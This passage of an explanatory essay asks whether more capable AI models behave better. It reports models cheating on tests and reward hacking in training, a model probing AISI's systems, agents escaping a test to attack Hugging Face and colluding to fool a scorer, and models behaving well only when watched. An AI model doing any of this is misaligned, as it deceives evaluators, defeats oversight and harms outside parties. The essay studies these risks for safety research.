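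The small differences near the top mean little. Faisal gives a margin of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, so one unusual scenario could account for a gap of that size. It could not account for the gap between 4 percent and 50.9 percent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

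A larger problem is that the companies differ in more than how capable their models are. They use different data, reward different behaviour in training, and put different amounts of work into stopping their models from cheating. The invented figures below show how these differences can make a comparison across companies misleading.

| Model | Capability score | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, small | 40 | 20% |
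| Company A, large | 50 | 30% |
| Company B, small | 60 | 2% |
| Company B, large | 70 | 5% |

Of the four models, the two more capable ones cheat much less, yet within each company the larger model cheats more than the smaller one. The reason is that Company B, which builds the more capable models, also trains its models better. A buyer could use the comparison across all four models to choose between the companies, but anyone who used it to predict what would happen if either company made its models more intelligent would be wrong.

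Comparing models from the same company removes some of this difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated less than Gemini 4 Hydrogen. But developers also change the training between versions, partly because earlier versions cheated, so the improvement may come from those changes, from greater capability, or from both.

Training can also make cheating worse. If an automatic grader decides the rewards in reinforcement learning, the model may learn to get high scores from the grader instead of doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) sets out a way to study this, using four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed only at capability and included no safety training. If reinforcement learning is the main cause of this behavior, then as training goes on, the model should respond more to its beliefs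 about what the grader rewards. The paper cites Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that o3 reasoned more about its grader over the course of this run.

In this case a model became more capable and also more likely to pursue a high score. This counts against the view that capability alone pushes a model to behave well, but the training rewarded high scores and could have produced both changes. Learning to cheat may also lead to other bad behaviour, as training on bad code did in Betley's experiment. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

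### How much harm a mistake can do

A model that cheats less often may still do more harm. Suppose one model cheats in 4 percent of its tasks and does an average of £100 of damage each time. Its more capable successor cheats in 1 percent but does an average of £1,000 of damage each time. The average damage per task rises from £4 to £10, although the successor behaves better by the usual measure. If people also give the successor more tasks, or more important ones, the total damage rises further.

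Two incidents in 2026 show how greater ability can make cheating more serious. In one, AISI gave a model a task that was impossible because of a setup mistake. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. In July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized bulletin board while they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. A model that could barely program might have been just as willing to cheat, but would have been unable to get outside the test environment.

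The connection between ability and harm also affects how to interpret the good record of current models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that one of the three threats the report covers is misalignment in high-stakes settings, which roughly means that a model with bad aims causes a catastrophe while doing important work. Anthropic judged this risk low. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined that judgment in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

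METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good values. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

METR did not find that the models had bad aims. But if people are safe mainly because the models can't do enough damage, making the models more intelligent removes some of that protection. The belief implies nearly the opposite, that each increase in intelligence should make people safer. Both could be partly true, since greater intelligence might improve a model's aims a little while greatly increasing the damage it could do. Most people in Myers and Everett's studies expected a more intelligent AI to be more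 moral but not safer, and they may have had something like this in mind.

### An experiment that would isolate intelligence

To find out how intelligence itself affects behaviour, researchers would need models that differ in capability but have had the same training in values. They could train models of increasing size on the same text, then give each one the same examples of good behaviour and run the same tests on all of them. Del Pinal and colleagues did the reverse by training models on different constitutions, which showed how much values can vary without a change in ability.

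Testing only models that were taught good values would not show whether greater capability itself improves behavior. A larger model generally learns whatever it is taught better, including honesty, and might behave better for that reason alone. Researchers would therefore also have to train some series of models on bad values and leave others without any training in values.

| Training in values | If intelligence itself makes minds good | If intelligence serves whatever values the training gave |
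|---|---|---|
| Honesty and care for people | Larger models behave better | Larger models behave better |
| Winning by any means | Larger models behave better, in spite of their training | Larger models cheat more, or more skilfully |
| None | Larger models behave better | No reason to expect improvement |

Companies try to make nearly all commercial models behave well, so these models belong in the first row, where the two theories make the same prediction. Tests of commercial models can therefore show steady improvement for years without supporting one theory over the other.

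There is a little evidence about the second row. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that training on insecure code made GPT-4o misbehave in about 20 percent of its answers to the selected questions, and GPT-4.1, a newer and generally more capable model, in about half. But the two models had also had different training before the experiment, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The o3 run is closer to the third row, except that it rewarded the model for high scores. A cleaner test would make models more capable in some other way, such as by training them on more text.

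The tests would also have to be fair. A weak model may look honest only because it failed to find a loophole, so the researchers should point the loophole out to every model. More capable models are also better at recognizing a test, and may behave well only because they think someone is watching. The researchers could check for this by making some tests obvious and others as realistic as possible. If the more capable models behaved much better only when the test was obvious, their good conduct would depend on believing they were watched.

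A company that already builds models in several sizes could run most of this experiment now. The second row is difficult because the most informative test would train the most capable model available to pursue bad ends, and that model is also the most likely to escape or do harm. Researchers can begin with small models, but a trend among small models may not continue in much more capable ones.
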